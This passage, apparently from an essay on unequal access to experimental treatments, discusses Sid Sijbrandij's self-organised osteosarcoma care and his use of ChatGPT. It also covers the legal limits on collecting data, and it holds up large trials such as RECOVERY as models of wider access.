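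The law may also prevent doctors from collecting data. Polak and colleagues report that Austria forbids systematic collection of safety and efficacy data when doctors treat a named patient with an unapproved drug, and that Sweden allows no data collection at all. These rules keep treatment separate from research, but they also deprive later patients of what doctors could have learned. An international registry for drugs like B would require changing these rules.

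### Who gets an untested treatment

Sid Sijbrandij, co-founder of the software company GitLab, learned in 2022 that he had osteosarcoma, a bone cancer. Fewer than 1,000 Americans a year develop it, and patients typically survive only months after a relapse, according to a researcher with the same disease who spoke at an OpenAI event. Sijbrandij's cancer returned in 2024. *Cancer Founder Mode* (2026) quotes his recollection that his doctors told him he had exhausted the standard treatments and that no trial fitted his case.

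In *From “default dead” to living the future of cancer care*, Sijbrandij describes leaving his job, flying to wherever the right expert was and forming his own panel of advisers. He received an mRNA vaccine made specifically for him. According to *Sid on Cancer* (2026), he also obtained drugs through compassionate use and travelled to Germany for a radioactive treatment aimed at markers on his tumour. In *I’m going Founder Mode on my cancer*, he reports no evidence of disease.

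He also used ChatGPT to connect his test results with published research and to prepare questions for specialists. OpenAI's *How Sid Sijbrandij used ChatGPT to move faster than cancer* credits this process with saving his life, but OpenAI is promoting its own product. He had several treatments, so nobody can be sure which of them worked or how much ChatGPT contributed.

Sijbrandij has tried to help others by sharing his medical data, which are free for anyone to use through the Rare Cancer Research Foundation's *Sid Sijbrandij's osteosarcoma dataset*. Refusing him treatment would not have helped other patients with osteosarcoma, but few of them could quit work, hire a team and fly to Germany as he did. Less wealthy patients may depend on luck, as Joseph Coates did when his partner managed to reach David Fajgenbaum.

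This inequality also distorts the evidence. People who can travel and organise their own care tend to be fitter than those who cannot, so a registry full of them would make the treatments look better than they are.

AI systems could make access more equal, since a small hospital can run the same software as a famous one, and many hospitals stock drugs like drug A. A laboratory that can do the right blood test quickly and a specialist who will take a phone call are harder to find. A hospital without any means of checking the AI's ranking would still have the ranking, but that is less useful than being able to check it.

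The plasma programme shows that wide access is possible. It enrolled patients at 2,211 hospitals and other sites, using one central ethics committee and a consent form in eight languages. Senefeld and colleagues report that 37% of the patients were Hispanic. RECOVERY ran in 177 NHS organisations, well beyond the leading research hospitals. Patients in the trial did not need money or a famous doctor for a chance at a new treatment, and doctors elsewhere could use the results.
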